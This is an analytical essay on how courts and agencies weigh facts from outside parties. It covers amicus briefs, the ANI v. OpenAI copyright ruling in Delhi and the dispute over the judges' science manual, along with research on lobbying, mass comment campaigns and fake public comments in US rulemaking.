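A more damaging figure reached the Supreme Court through the Solicitor General, its most trusted amicus. In *McKune v. Lile* (2002), about a prison treatment programme for sex offenders, Justice Kennedy's lead opinion said that as many as 80% of untreated offenders might reoffend. In 2015, Ira and Tara Ellman traced the claim from the Solicitor General's brief to a Justice Department handbook, and from there to a 1986 article in *Psychology Today*. The article, by people who ran a treatment programme, offered no evidence for it.

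A year later, the Court repeated *McKune*'s description of the risk as "frightening and high" when it upheld a public register of sex offenders, and lower courts have quoted the phrase in dozens of opinions. A Justice Department study published in 2003 found that 5.3% of released sex offenders were arrested for another sex crime within three years. Arrest figures exclude unreported crimes, and three years is a short period, but longer studies have also found rates far below 80%.

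The Court treated that number as more reliable each time it passed from one document to another. A justice who had asked for the original article would have seen the problem in a few minutes. Citing the underlying source instead of the brief would be an easy improvement, because someone in the justice's office would have to look at it.

Defenders of amicus facts reply that judges have to know something about the world, and that a trial about one person's contract or arrest may not supply that knowledge. The clerks in Lynch's study mostly agreed, with 54% saying they would give more attention to briefs with social science data and 25% saying they would give less. Parties often lack the space for such material, and one clerk had often wished for more facts than the parties had given. The clerks who would give such briefs less attention thought that the data were easy to manipulate and belonged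 in the trial court, where the other side could test them.

A judge who finds no background facts in the briefs can search the internet instead. That may be worse, because the parties might never learn what the judge read. A brief is at least public, and the other side can answer it.

How well the parties can answer amici depends on time and space. After the side that lost in the lower court files its main brief in the Supreme Court, the opposing party and then its amici file theirs. The first side may then reply in up to 6,000 words. If eight amici each used the 8,000 words allowed to them, the lawyers writing the reply would have to deal with 64,000 words of amicus argument as well as the opponent's own brief. They naturally spend most of the reply on the opponent. In AI cases, they may also be unable to check a developer's claim about its own model without access to the model.

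### Ways to check a claim

Courts have several ways to test a factual claim, and use the more thorough ones least.

| Check | What happens | Main cost | How often US courts use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply by the other side | The opposing party disputes the claim in its brief | Space in a short brief | Open to the parties in nearly every case, but often not used on amicus facts |
| Return to the trial court | A lower court hears evidence on the point | Months or years of delay | Occasionally |
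| Court-appointed expert | A neutral expert reports, and both sides may ask questions | Fees, which the parties usually pay in civil cases | Rarely |
| Technical adviser | A specialist explains the subject to the judge in private | Fees, and little chance for the parties to object | Rarely, mostly in patent cases |
| Tutorial | The parties' experts teach the judge the basics | A day or so of court time, and the experts' fees | Often in patent cases, seldom elsewhere |
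| Amicus chosen by the court | A lawyer argues a point at the judges' request | The lawyer's time, usually unpaid | A few Supreme Court cases a term at most |

The Supreme Court can decline to rely on an untested claim. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), it upheld a law school's use of race in admissions, and the majority cited a brief from retired military leaders who said that the armed forces needed a diverse officer corps. Justice O'Connor mentioned the brief when she summarised the decision aloud, which Lynch calls a rare practice. In the 2023 case in which the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions, the federal government made a similar argument as an amicus on behalf of the military academies. The Court left open whether the academies could consider race in admissions, because none of them was a party and no lower court had addressed the question.

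Sending a case back to the lower courts is slower but produces actual evidence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about state laws on how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered. Judges cannot do this for every doubtful number, and the parties pay for the extra year or more of litigation.

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has given federal judges a formal power to appoint experts since 1975. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research and education agency, surveyed trial judges for a report published in 1993. Only about a fifth had ever appointed an expert, and about half of those had done so once. Judges said that few cases needed a court-appointed expert and that they were reluctant to interfere with the parties' control of the evidence.

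A court-appointed expert can be worth the expense when the two sides' estimates are far apart. In *Oracle v. Google*, a copyright case about the code in Android phones, Judge William Alsup appointed an economist to assess damages because the companies' figures differed by billions of dollars. Finding a neutral expert is harder in AI cases because many of the people who understand the largest models work for developers or have taken research money from them.

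Tutorials are a cheaper way for a judge to learn the technical background. In 2018, Judge Alsup held one on climate science in a suit by San Francisco and Oakland against oil companies. Chevron's lawyer accepted much of the scientific consensus, so the basic science was clearly not the main dispute. Several scientists who doubted parts of that consensus filed material as amici, and the judge asked them who had funded their work. Before any trial, he had learned which claims both sides accepted and which outsiders had something to disclose. A tutorial on how a language model stores text would be similarly useful in an AI copyright case, provided that both sides' experts had access to the model.

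When the US Supreme Court appoints its own amicus, it is usually to defend a ruling that neither party still supports. That lawyer has a side to defend and is no more neutral about facts than anyone else. Indian courts, by contrast, often appoint an amicus to help the judge with the whole case.

### Two amici chosen by a court in Delhi

ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. It claimed that OpenAI had copied its stories to train the models behind ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT reproduced them in its answers. At the first hearing, Justice Amit Bansal set out four legal questions and appointed two amici. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*, the court wanted one practising copyright lawyer and one academic. It chose Adarsh Ramanujan, an advocate, and Arul George Scaria, a professor at the National Law School of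 India University.

Six interested organisations also took part in the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI Opco LLC* (2026). Associations of book publishers, digital news publishers and record companies supported ANI, while a start-up and two policy groups supported OpenAI. The judge let them argue only about the four legal questions. He heard argument on 21 days between February 2025 and March 2026, and ruled on 24 July 2026.

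The judge refused to order OpenAI to stop using ANI's work while the case continues. Indian law permits "fair dealing" for purposes such as "private or personal use, including research", and he held provisionally that training on freely available articles could qualify, even for a commercial company. AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) lists his other reasons: ANI had not blocked OpenAI's web crawler or shown that it had lost subscribers, and money could compensate ANI if it won at trial, since it had once offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million.

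The two amici disagreed about whether Indian copyright law covers training on servers in the United States. Scaria agreed with OpenAI that it does not. Ramanujan argued that training begins when the company takes data from India, before any storage abroad. The judge provisionally took Ramanujan's view, calling storage on US servers the last step in a chain that starts with access to the works in India.

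This is some of the best evidence in the case that an appointed amicus shaped the reasoning. In the judge's account of the arguments on this question, ANI and its supporters relied on where ANI is based and where OpenAI finds its customers, and only Ramanujan described a sequence from access in India to storage overseas. But the judge wrote that account, so some of the similar wording may be his. He also cited earlier Delhi decisions that refused to let foreign companies escape Indian law by keeping their servers abroad, and might have reached the same result without Ramanujan.

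The Delhi High Court quoted a weak figure from Scaria's submission on memorisation, meaning a model's ability to reproduce passages from its training data. The submission said that studies had found memorisation in about 0.03% of sample images during attempts to extract training data, but the case was about news text. The figure comes from a 2023 study in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried to recover 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and succeeded with about a hundred. The law professor Matthew Sag described the research, Scaria cited Sag, and the judge quoted Scaria.

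The figure is weak evidence of how often a chatbot repeats a news story. Scaria added in the submission that extraction worked mostly for images that appeared more than a hundred times in the data. ANI had argued that its stories appear on many subscribers' websites, which makes a model more likely to memorise them.

The judge also relied on evidence from an American lawsuit against Meta, in which experts could extract no more than 50 words and punctuation marks at a time from Meta's Llama models. That evidence concerned another company's models, and ANI could not question the experts. Three days after the ruling, the judge corrected it because he had attributed the passage to a different American case. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) later found that one of the larger Llama models had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, so results from one set of books and models may not hold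 for others.

The judge decided the point on dates that OpenAI's lawyers had pointed out, not on either number. OpenAI's models had finished training by April 2024, while the ANI stories in the complaint dated from August and September of that year. The models could not have memorised stories that did not yet exist, so the judge concluded that ChatGPT had probably looked them up online. On this point, the opposing party's facts and arguments influenced the judge more than the neutral amici did.

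The court's amici had no client, which removes one reason to distrust them, but both were lawyers summarising technical work outside their field. Ramanujan did warn that a trial would have to settle whether OpenAI's models keep ANI's text. Scaria also went beyond legal questions. According to Legal Era's *ANI vs. OpenAI*, he told the court that limiting language models' access to copyrighted material would make misinformation worse. The judge was no better able to test that forecast than if an interested party had made it. A computer scientist among the appointees might have caught the problem with the 0.03% figure.

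Appointing two amici was still useful because their disagreement about foreign servers showed the judge that the question was open, which a single amicus could have hidden.

ANI has appealed, arguing that the public availability of its stories gives OpenAI no right to copy and store them (Bar and Bench, *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief*). It also argues that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not the broader American fair use (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026). *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal* (Thapliyal, 2026) reports that a two-judge bench agreed on 15 September 2026 to take up the appeal and asked OpenAI to respond. The main suit still has to go to trial, and all of the July findings are provisional.

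### The dispute over the judges' science manual

American federal judges can also consult a source independent of the parties, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center publishes with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It explains subjects such as statistics, epidemiology and DNA testing to judges who must decide whether to admit expert evidence. The fourth edition, released at the end of December 2025, added chapters on artificial intelligence and climate science.

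In January 2026 a group of Republican state attorneys general asked the Center to withdraw the climate chapter. They said it presented disputed questions as settled while courts were hearing lawsuits about them, and that its authors were too close to one side. In February the Center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, told West Virginia's attorney general that the Center had removed it. The National Academies kept the full version on their own website.

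The objectors had an interest in the outcome, since West Virginia was leading a challenge by more than twenty states to a New York law that charges fossil fuel companies for climate damage. They also had a reasonable point, because a judge can rely on the manual without the parties cross-examining its authors, much as a judge can with a fact from an amicus brief. But removing the chapter leaves judges no better informed and more dependent on the parties' experts and on amici, who have interests of their own. The Center could have kept the chapter and published the objections beside it, or asked other scientists to review the disputed passages.

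The AI chapter, which was not removed, introduces judges to machine learning and to the questions they should ask about evidence that AI systems produce, such as a facial recognition match. It could also help a judge follow a dispute about AI training, though it does not replace evidence about a particular model. Developers and rights holders now have billions of dollars at stake in how judges understand the technology, and they have seen from the climate dispute that an organised complaint can get a chapter removed within weeks.

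## Whether organised comments change agency rules

Most researchers who compare an agency's proposed rule with its final rule find that the final rule moves towards what organised commenters asked for. They disagree about which commenters gain. Some of the strongest evidence of business influence concerns the period before the agency has drafted a rule.

### Comparing the draft with the final rule

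Researchers usually list what each organisation asked for in its comment, then compare the proposed and final rules to see whether the agency did it. In the dissertation chapter *Policy Influence*, Devin Judge-Lord had coders score each organisation from 2, if the agency granted most of its requests, to −2, if the rule moved decidedly the other way. Suppose an agency proposes that developers report serious AI incidents within three days. A trade association asks for thirty days, a safety organisation asks for one, and the final rule allows ten. The association gets a positive score and the safety organisation a negative one.

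Judge-Lord calls this lobbying success rather than influence because the agency might have moved from three days to ten anyway, perhaps after its own staff pointed out that three was impractical. Yackee (2019) similarly warns in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* that most research in the field looks for patterns in rules that agencies happened to write, which makes firm claims about causes difficult.

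The scores can mislead in other ways. A group that asks the agency to keep its proposal is scored as successful whenever officials leave the proposal unchanged. Deleting a form and deleting a safety requirement may each count as one change. If forty organisations sign the same letter and the agency accepts it, counting by organisation gives forty successes, so Judge-Lord scores each coalition once. When an agency abandons a rule, there is no final text to compare, although stopping the rule may be the biggest possible win for its opponents.

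Some researchers instead measure how much of a comment's wording reappears in the final rule, or how often the agency cites the comment. They can cover thousands of comments this way, but agencies also repeat and cite arguments that they reject.

### Which requests agencies accept

*When Will They Listen?*, by the policy scholar Stuart Shapiro, identifies 708 issues that commenters raised about twelve federal rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million. The agencies made a change on 42% of the issues. They agreed to 54% of requests to clarify the wording and 38% of requests to change the substance. They agreed with 29% of economic comments and 14% of legal ones.

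Agencies rejected requests for a stricter rule slightly more often than requests for a looser one (65% versus 59%). They wrote longer replies when several commenters raised the same issue, but they were no more likely to agree.

Even the 38% may overstate what commenters achieved. Shapiro suggests that agencies sometimes "over-propose". An agency that wants eight requirements might propose ten and drop two when companies complain. The usual method would count this as two successes for the companies, although the agency got the rule it wanted.

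Legal objections drew the longest replies, although agencies accepted them least often. An agency that concedes a point about its legal authority may lose the whole rule, so it has reason to argue at length. A researcher who measures influence by the words that comments share with the agency's text could therefore give a high score to comments the agency rejected.

### Business and money

In 2006 Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee published the best-known evidence that agencies favour companies. They analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that business commenters influenced the final rules while other commenters did not. Business filed 57% of the comments and had more influence when its share was larger. The rules came from four agencies that deal with workplace safety, employment standards, railways and highways, according to the Center for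 Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation.

When businesses submit a larger share of the comments, they may have more influence because officials hear fewer counter-arguments. But companies may write in large numbers mainly when a proposal contains mistakes, which officials might have corrected after a single letter. In a related study of 40 rules, Susan Yackee found that agencies responded less to interest groups when Congress had given clear instructions. Organised comments therefore seem to have the most scope to change a rule when the statute is vague.

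The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* describes a study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues of more than 260,000 comments on financial rules that seven agencies wrote under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. Wealthier organisations commented more often, and agencies put more of the text from those organisations' comments into final rules. Comments from companies worth more than $10 billion contained around 1,000 technical terms, compared with about 100 for smaller companies. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more of the comment's words appearing in the final rule.

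Carpenter and colleagues conclude that "money buys technical and legal sophistication", which in turn seems to lead to rule changes. But a long comment full of citations also gives an agency more to quote when it disagrees, and legal objections did badly in Shapiro's sample. The 14 words are better evidence that officials engaged with a comment than that they accepted it.

A 2025 study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, comes closer to linking individual letters to specific rule changes. Qianzhou Du and three other professors summarise it in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking*. They collected more than 6,000 letters on 25 corporate governance rules that the SEC proposed and finalised between 2007 and 2023. The SEC cites letters in footnotes when it discusses a material change, and the researchers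 checked whether each change went the way the cited letters had asked.

In more than 95% of their letters, public companies sought less oversight of managers or more freedom for them, compared with 28% for academics, 23% for institutional investors and 8% for individuals. Companies' letters received 70% more citations than academics' and were associated with an average of 0.34 more net favourable changes. The gap was larger on rules with more significant effects on governance.

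Du and colleagues then used share prices to judge whether the successful letters had served investors. Over the three days around each final rule's release, shares fell by 0.7% relative to the market in companies whose pro-management letters the SEC had cited alongside a matching change, and rose by 0.7% in companies whose letters it had not cited. Investors apparently thought that managers whose letters were cited had gained at shareholders' expense.

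However, the same rule applied to both groups, so the gap must come from differences between the companies, such as how much their managers stood to gain from a looser rule. The SEC may also cite a letter to justify a change it had already chosen, as judges do with briefs. Most research on comments examines only whether they succeeded. Du and colleagues also offer evidence on whether successful comments improved the rules, and for shareholders they seem not to have.

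### Coalitions and former officials

Organisations can agree on a position before they comment. Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that larger coalitions had more influence, and that influence also depended on how far the groups lobbying on a rule agreed. According to Susan Yackee's review, theirs is one of several studies that draw on 36 Department of Transportation rules and almost 500 comments. Judge-Lord takes from their study the idea that a coalition gives officials both technical information and political information about how widely people support a position.

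Shapiro found that agencies were no more likely to accept a point when several commenters raised it, which seems to contradict this. But members of a coalition have often had to settle differences with each other, unlike companies that separately make the same complaint.

Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist, studied which coalitions have the most influence on agency rules, using cosigned comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that brought together different kinds of organisation, according to the Maxwell School's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021). They did not favour business-dominated or bipartisan coalitions. Coalitions also had more influence when they were larger and better resourced, and when the rule attracted little attention.

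An official has good reason to trust a diverse coalition, because its members are less likely to make the same mistakes. The result for bipartisan coalitions fits this explanation, because people from two parties may know the same things about an industry.

Groups that speak for minorities often lobby in coalitions, but Dwidar's dissertation, *Power to the Partner*, found that coalitions alone did not significantly increase their influence. These groups gained influence when more of their partners were elite organisations, while mainstream groups gained it from coalitions generally. A diverse coalition may therefore succeed partly because one of its members has money and good lawyers.

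In Dwidar and Thomas's *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, interest groups with more former federal employees among their lobbyists were no more successful than others at getting their wording into final rules, although hiring former officials might be another way to learn what persuades an agency. Groups with more lobbyists from federal agencies did no better either. The study covered 1,849 comments that 50 groups sent to 86 agencies between 2000 and 2016. It counted the words each comment shared with the final rule in runs of at least six, and controlled for the comment's similarity to the original proposal.

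The finding on agencies is based on few people. Of the 749 lobbyists, 418 had worked in the federal government, but only 49 had worked in an agency. Dwidar and Thomas also counted experience at any agency, so a former Forest Service official would count when a group commented on hospital payments. The study therefore provides little evidence about the value of a lobbyist who used to work for the agency writing the rule. Dwidar and Thomas suggest that former officials may help most by telling a group about a rule before the agency proposes it.

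They also checked whether shared wording reflects the agency's replies to comments. They could remove those replies from 58% of the final rules, and for those rules the scores with and without the replies had a correlation of 0.98. This makes it less likely that the replies explain Carpenter's result, but a comment and a rule could still share words because both quote the same statute.

### Lobbying before the proposal

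A study that starts from the published proposal leaves out changes won during drafting, so it can give a badly wrong picture of who got what. Suppose a company wants ten things from a rule. It persuades officials of six during drafting, asks for the other four in its comment and gets one. A charity that nobody consulted during drafting asks for all ten things it wants in its comment and gets four. The charity's comment succeeded on 40% of its requests and the company's on 25%, but the company got seven of the things it wanted and the charity got four.

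Officials have good reason to settle a rule's content before proposing it, since a big change afterwards can require a new round of comments. Agencies generally do not have to record who contacted them before the proposal.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had chosen to log many of these contacts, which gave Wagner, Barnes and Peters an unusually good record to study in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011). They examined 90 rules that limit toxic air pollution from industries such as boat building and coke production.

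| | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments, per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

The EPA's own requests for information led to another 86 written exchanges with industry per rule. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to base its limits on the cleanest existing plants, and companies hold most of the data about their plants. One EPA official told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese that without industry's help the agency would write "ridiculous" rules from textbooks. The number of contacts therefore reflects the EPA's need for information as well as industry pressure.

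Companies can also draft the rule themselves. Another of Coglianese's interviewees, from a corporation, described spending about nine months on a 300-page document, including a draft regulation, and giving it to the EPA before officials had really started work on the rule. An agency writing rules on AI testing would face a similar problem, because developers hold the test results and incident logs.

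After receiving comments, the EPA made about 13 significant changes per rule, and 83% of them weakened the rule. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. These figures are rough. The EPA seldom named the commenter behind a change, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry wanted the weaker version. Their student coders also often disagreed, and their agreement score was as low as 0.36 on one measure, against a target of 0.75.

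Rules with more industry comments were weakened more often (a correlation of 0.56). But rules with more comments from public interest groups also had more changes in industry's favour. A simple explanation may be that a large, complicated rule attracts more comments from everyone and has more provisions to change.

Environmental groups influenced when these rules appeared, while industry had more say over their content. Courts had set deadlines for 66 of the 90 rules, almost certainly because the groups had sued over missed statutory dates. Wagner and colleagues point out that the deadlines may even have helped industry, since an agency in a hurry relies more on whoever has the data.

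The Transportation studies found that early commenters shaped what the department proposed and sometimes stopped rules they did not want. Susan Yackee's *Ex Parte*, which drew on a survey of early participants, found signs that off-the-record conversations with officials have both effects, which she calls "agenda building" and "agenda blocking". Participants may overrate their own influence, but the department's published documents supported the same conclusion.

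Alex Acs and Cary Coglianese studied whether business lobbying keeps agencies from proposing rules. According to The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*, they found that a one-standard-deviation rise in lobbying was associated with 25% fewer proposals across 69 agencies from 2008 to 2014. They argue that lobbying works as a warning, because officials learn from it which companies have the money and the will to fight a rule in Congress or the courts. Recent lobbying mattered more than older lobbying, which fits this account. Agencies were nearly certain to withdraw a proposal if companies had spent heavily on lobbying them before publication and then opposed it.

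Companies probably lobby hardest when an agency is planning many rules. That would make lobbying and proposals rise together, so it cannot explain why proposals fell. Something else, such as a hostile Congress that encourages lobbyists and discourages regulators, might cause both more lobbying and fewer proposals. The finding about withdrawals probably concerns a small number of rules, because agencies seldom withdraw a proposal. They formally withdrew fewer than 2% in Dwidar and Thomas's data.

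### After the comments close

Lobbying continues after the comment period, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews important rules and can ask for changes before agencies publish them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that rules changed more when interest groups lobbied the reviewers. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. According to Susan Yackee's review, the text of rules that attracted such lobbying changed by an average of 18% during the final review between 2005 and 2011.

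Agencies also revise rules that are supposedly finished. The EPA revised 70% of the air pollution rules at least once, and those rules were revised five times on average, mostly without a new round of comments. Industry alone challenged nine rules, public interest groups alone challenged four, and both challenged another seven.

A group can lose in court what it won with its comments. Wagner and colleagues cite a rule on wood preserving for which Coglianese counted 267 commenters, but only three groups went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had been very active in the rulemaking but stayed out of the lawsuit, and the litigation undercut positions they had successfully argued for. A study that looked only at the final rule would have counted those positions as successes.

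### Do companies win, or do broad coalitions?

Some of these studies suggest that business gets its way, while Dwidar's suggests that diverse coalitions do better than business-dominated ones.

| Study | Rules | Measure | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Labour and transport, 1994–2001 | Influence on the content of final rules | Business |
| Wagner and colleagues | Toxic air pollution, 1994–2009 | Changes that weakened or strengthened a rule | Industry |
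| Carpenter and colleagues | Finance, after 2010 | Comment text in the final rule | Wealthier organisations |
| Du and colleagues | Corporate governance, 2007–2023 | Citations beside matching changes | Public companies, compared with academics |
| Dwidar | Nearly 350 federal rules, 2005–2015 | Text analysis of cosigned comments | Diverse coalitions |

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Dwidar compared cosigned comments only with one another. That comparison leaves out trade associations that comment alone, although one association may speak for hundreds of companies. Diverse coalitions can also include companies. Dwidar's finding that business-dominated coalitions got no special treatment therefore doesn't show that companies have less influence than charities.

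The choice of agencies probably explains some of the remaining difference. Business did well on rules whose costs fell on one industry that held most of the relevant data, such as railways or chemical plants. A government-wide sample also includes rules on which other groups know as much as companies do.

Which party holds the White House can also affect the results. Judge-Lord found that corporations overwhelmingly opposed the rules proposed under President Obama and were more supportive of those proposed under President Trump. A company that supports a proposal succeeds if officials leave it unchanged, so the same company could look weak in one period and powerful in the next. But this can't explain all of the conflict between the studies. Yackee and Yackee found a business advantage mostly under President Clinton, and the Dodd-Frank rules date largely from the Obama years, as do most of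 the rules Dwidar studied.

Differences in how researchers measure success do not fully explain the conflicting findings either. Carpenter and Dwidar both used the text of comments and rules, but Carpenter found an advantage for wealth and Dwidar found one for diversity. Early contact with officials cannot explain the difference, because it would hide some business influence from every study that begins with the proposed rule. All of these studies may therefore understate how much business gets.

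Agencies seem to change their rules when a well-argued position meets little organised opposition, which would explain most of the findings. In the rules Yackee and Yackee studied, business gained more as its share of the comments grew, and Haeder and Yackee found more change when only business lobbied the White House. A diverse coalition also reduces opposition, by signing up groups that might otherwise have objected. In both cases, officials have less reason to fear a lawsuit from someone with a good argument.

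Resources still matter, because public interest groups that lobbied the White House without opposition did not get the same result. Judge-Lord also found that coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them, and that legislators disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions.

If a union, a manufacturer and a consumer group agree on a text, each has had a chance to catch the others' mistakes. If only manufacturers comment, officials cannot tell whether everyone else agrees or could not afford to take part. But a mixed coalition may be less independent than it looks. Bertrand and colleagues found that companies give money to some of the non-profits that comment on the same rules.

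Carpenter and colleagues suggest giving poorer commenters legal help or subsidies. A funder could test this by choosing recipients at random from the applicants. If the groups that received help won more of their requests than the others, that would be good evidence that expertise changes rules. If they did not, wealthy organisations probably succeed more because of advantages that a better comment cannot provide, such as access to officials before a rule is proposed.

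## Mass comment campaigns and machine-written submissions

Most studies of organised comments leave out the letters that ordinary people send, although these make up nearly all the comments that agencies receive. For *Public Pressure*, Judge-Lord collected more than 58 million comments on federal rules from regulations.gov, the government's comment website. Between 2005 and 2020, agencies invited comments on 42,426 dockets, the files that hold the documents for each rulemaking. Organised campaigns targeted 816 of these dockets, about 2%, which received 99% of the comments. More than a third of proposed rules received no comments.

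### How a mass campaign works

An advocacy group writes a short letter about a proposed rule and emails it to the people on its mailing list, who add their names and click to send it. The group can pay a specialist firm for the software or for more names. Many campaigns also collect postcodes so the group can forward each letter to the signer's member of Congress.

The letters in a mass comment campaign usually support a technical comment from the same side. When the EPA proposed a rule in 2014 on which waters the Clean Water Act protects, the Natural Resources Defense Council sent 69 pages of legal and technical argument. The council and 14 allied groups also gathered about 944,000 letters.

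A few large organisations run most of the campaigns. Judge-Lord found that ten of them, nine of them environmental groups, generated 44% of all comments, and the top hundred generated 75%. In a sample classified by hand, coalitions pursuing a broad public cause led 183 of the 244 campaigns and averaged about 205,000 comments each. Coalitions pursuing private interests, mostly businesses, averaged about 50,000.

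Brookings' *More than spam?* found a similar imbalance in EPA rules from 2007 to 2014. Of 359 proposals, 57 drew at least one campaign, and advocacy groups sponsored three and a half times as many campaigns as industry did. Most campaigns (57%) asked the agency to adopt the rule as proposed.

Companies have less need for mass letters because they can usually talk to officials directly. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas trade association, lobbied on 399 rules but ran only three campaigns in its own name. It also paid for the websites of two groups, Energy Citizens and Energy Nation, whose staff handed out shirts and hats in exchange for signatures. On one offshore drilling plan, most people who signed one group's letter had also signed the other's.

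Judge-Lord calls a campaign "astroturf" when its sponsor uses payment or deception to create an appearance of public support. The payday lender Axcess Financial gathered nearly 700,000 comments against a rule on short-term loans, partly by having shop staff ask customers to write. Many customers seemed to believe that the rule would close the shop, and a few complained about the practices it was meant to limit. Judge-Lord found that such campaigns are rare and that nearly all of them opposed a large public interest campaign.

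### Whether campaigns help their organisers

*Policy Influence* also compares coalitions with and without a mass campaign, on the same success scale from −2 to 2. Public interest coalitions that ran a campaign scored about one point lower than those that didn't, after allowing for the agency, the president, the coalition's size and the side it took. Private coalitions with a campaign scored slightly higher than those without, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

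The letters probably did not cause the public interest coalitions' losses. Many of the coalitions' campaigns opposed rules that the Trump administration was determined to issue. A group may campaign against such a rule with little hope of changing it, because the campaign attracts supporters and donors for the next dispute. A business has less reason to pay for a campaign it expects to lose. This selection effect could hide a modest benefit from the letters.

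Supporting the agency's proposal was the best predictor of success. It added about 1.5 points, partly because the scale counts an unchanged proposal as a win for its supporters.

Letters could also influence a rule through Congress. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed a register of people who did not want telemarketing calls, thousands of people wrote in support. Officials told Judge-Lord that the response scared off members of Congress the industry was relying on to stop the rule. But there is little statistical evidence that this is a general pattern. Judge-Lord writes in the summary that coalitions with more support in Congress did better, but each additional member was associated with a gain of less than a hundredth of a point once the model allowed for other factors.

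### Burying an agency in technical material

An agency can read a million copies of one letter in little more time than a single copy, but a long technical comment takes much more work. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that well-funded parties can gain control of a rule by submitting more material than anyone else can handle.

The agency has to consider everything commenters send, yet they face no limit on length and no duty to condense it. A company can therefore send data, memos and legal objections throughout the process. Other groups have to study all this material to answer it. Those without the money or expertise drop out, and the agency then hears mainly from one side.

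Wagner calls the missing limits "filter failure" and the resulting control "information capture". Information capture can happen even if officials are determined to resist pressure and the company isn't trying to overwhelm them. Wagner and colleagues later measured an imbalance in informal contacts over air pollution rules, which fits this account.

Wagner's proposed remedies include having courts defer more to an agency when a wide range of interests has participated vigorously, appointing advocates for unrepresented interests, and requiring participants to condense their material.

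Filtering out comments may do more harm than the saved staff time is worth. Most rules attract very few comments, so a general limit would mostly affect rules with no volume problem. If an agency did receive 20,000 individually worded letters, spending three minutes on each would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person, which is little for a rule that affects millions of people. If a filter removed the one letter that showed a serious flaw, the agency could issue a bad rule and then lose it in court. Judge-Lord adds that people who join campaigns are not typical of the public, but are probably more typical than the few insiders who otherwise take part.

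This is a strong argument against filtering letters from the public, but a weaker one against asking a company to summarise 300 pages of engineering data, because few people have the expertise to read that data and a good summary excludes nobody.

### The fake net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. In 2021 the New York Attorney General's office concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake, the Associated Press reported (Arbel, 2021).

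Fake comments came from both sides. Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy* (2023) reports that a campaign led by broadband companies produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. The companies had hired lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketing, which attached real people's names and addresses to many of the comments without their consent. One computer science student submitted more than 7 million comments in favour of keeping the rules, under fake names and addresses generated by a program.

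Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, while the Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud (Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*). The FCC repealed the rules, as it had proposed before any of the comments arrived, so the fake ones may have made no difference.

The fake comments were also crude, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that regulators caught many of them only because hundreds of thousands were so similar. In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, Farrell and Schneier warned in 2021 that AI would make it possible to produce just as many comments that seemed genuine.

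### Letters in other people's names, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against a plan to charge fees on new gas heaters and encourage electric ones. Staff had estimated that the plan would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. More than 20,000 emails opposing the plan came through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. Most items on the board's agenda draw fewer than ten comments.

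One of the emails that made staff suspicious thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people had sent a message and three knew nothing about it (Takemura, *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*).

The three denials show that some of the names were used without permission, but not how many. The five people who replied were not a random sample, since people who learn that someone has used their name may be more likely to reply. Even in a random sample of five, three denials would be consistent with anything from about 15% to 95% of the emails being false.

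Nobody has established that AI wrote the emails. CiviClick's chief executive told Takemura that the firm had not used its AI tools in this campaign. The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the *Times* that the emails had almost certainly influenced it, and the consultant who ran the campaign said the same, though he had a service to sell. But nearly 40 local governments also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate the campaign (CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, 2026).

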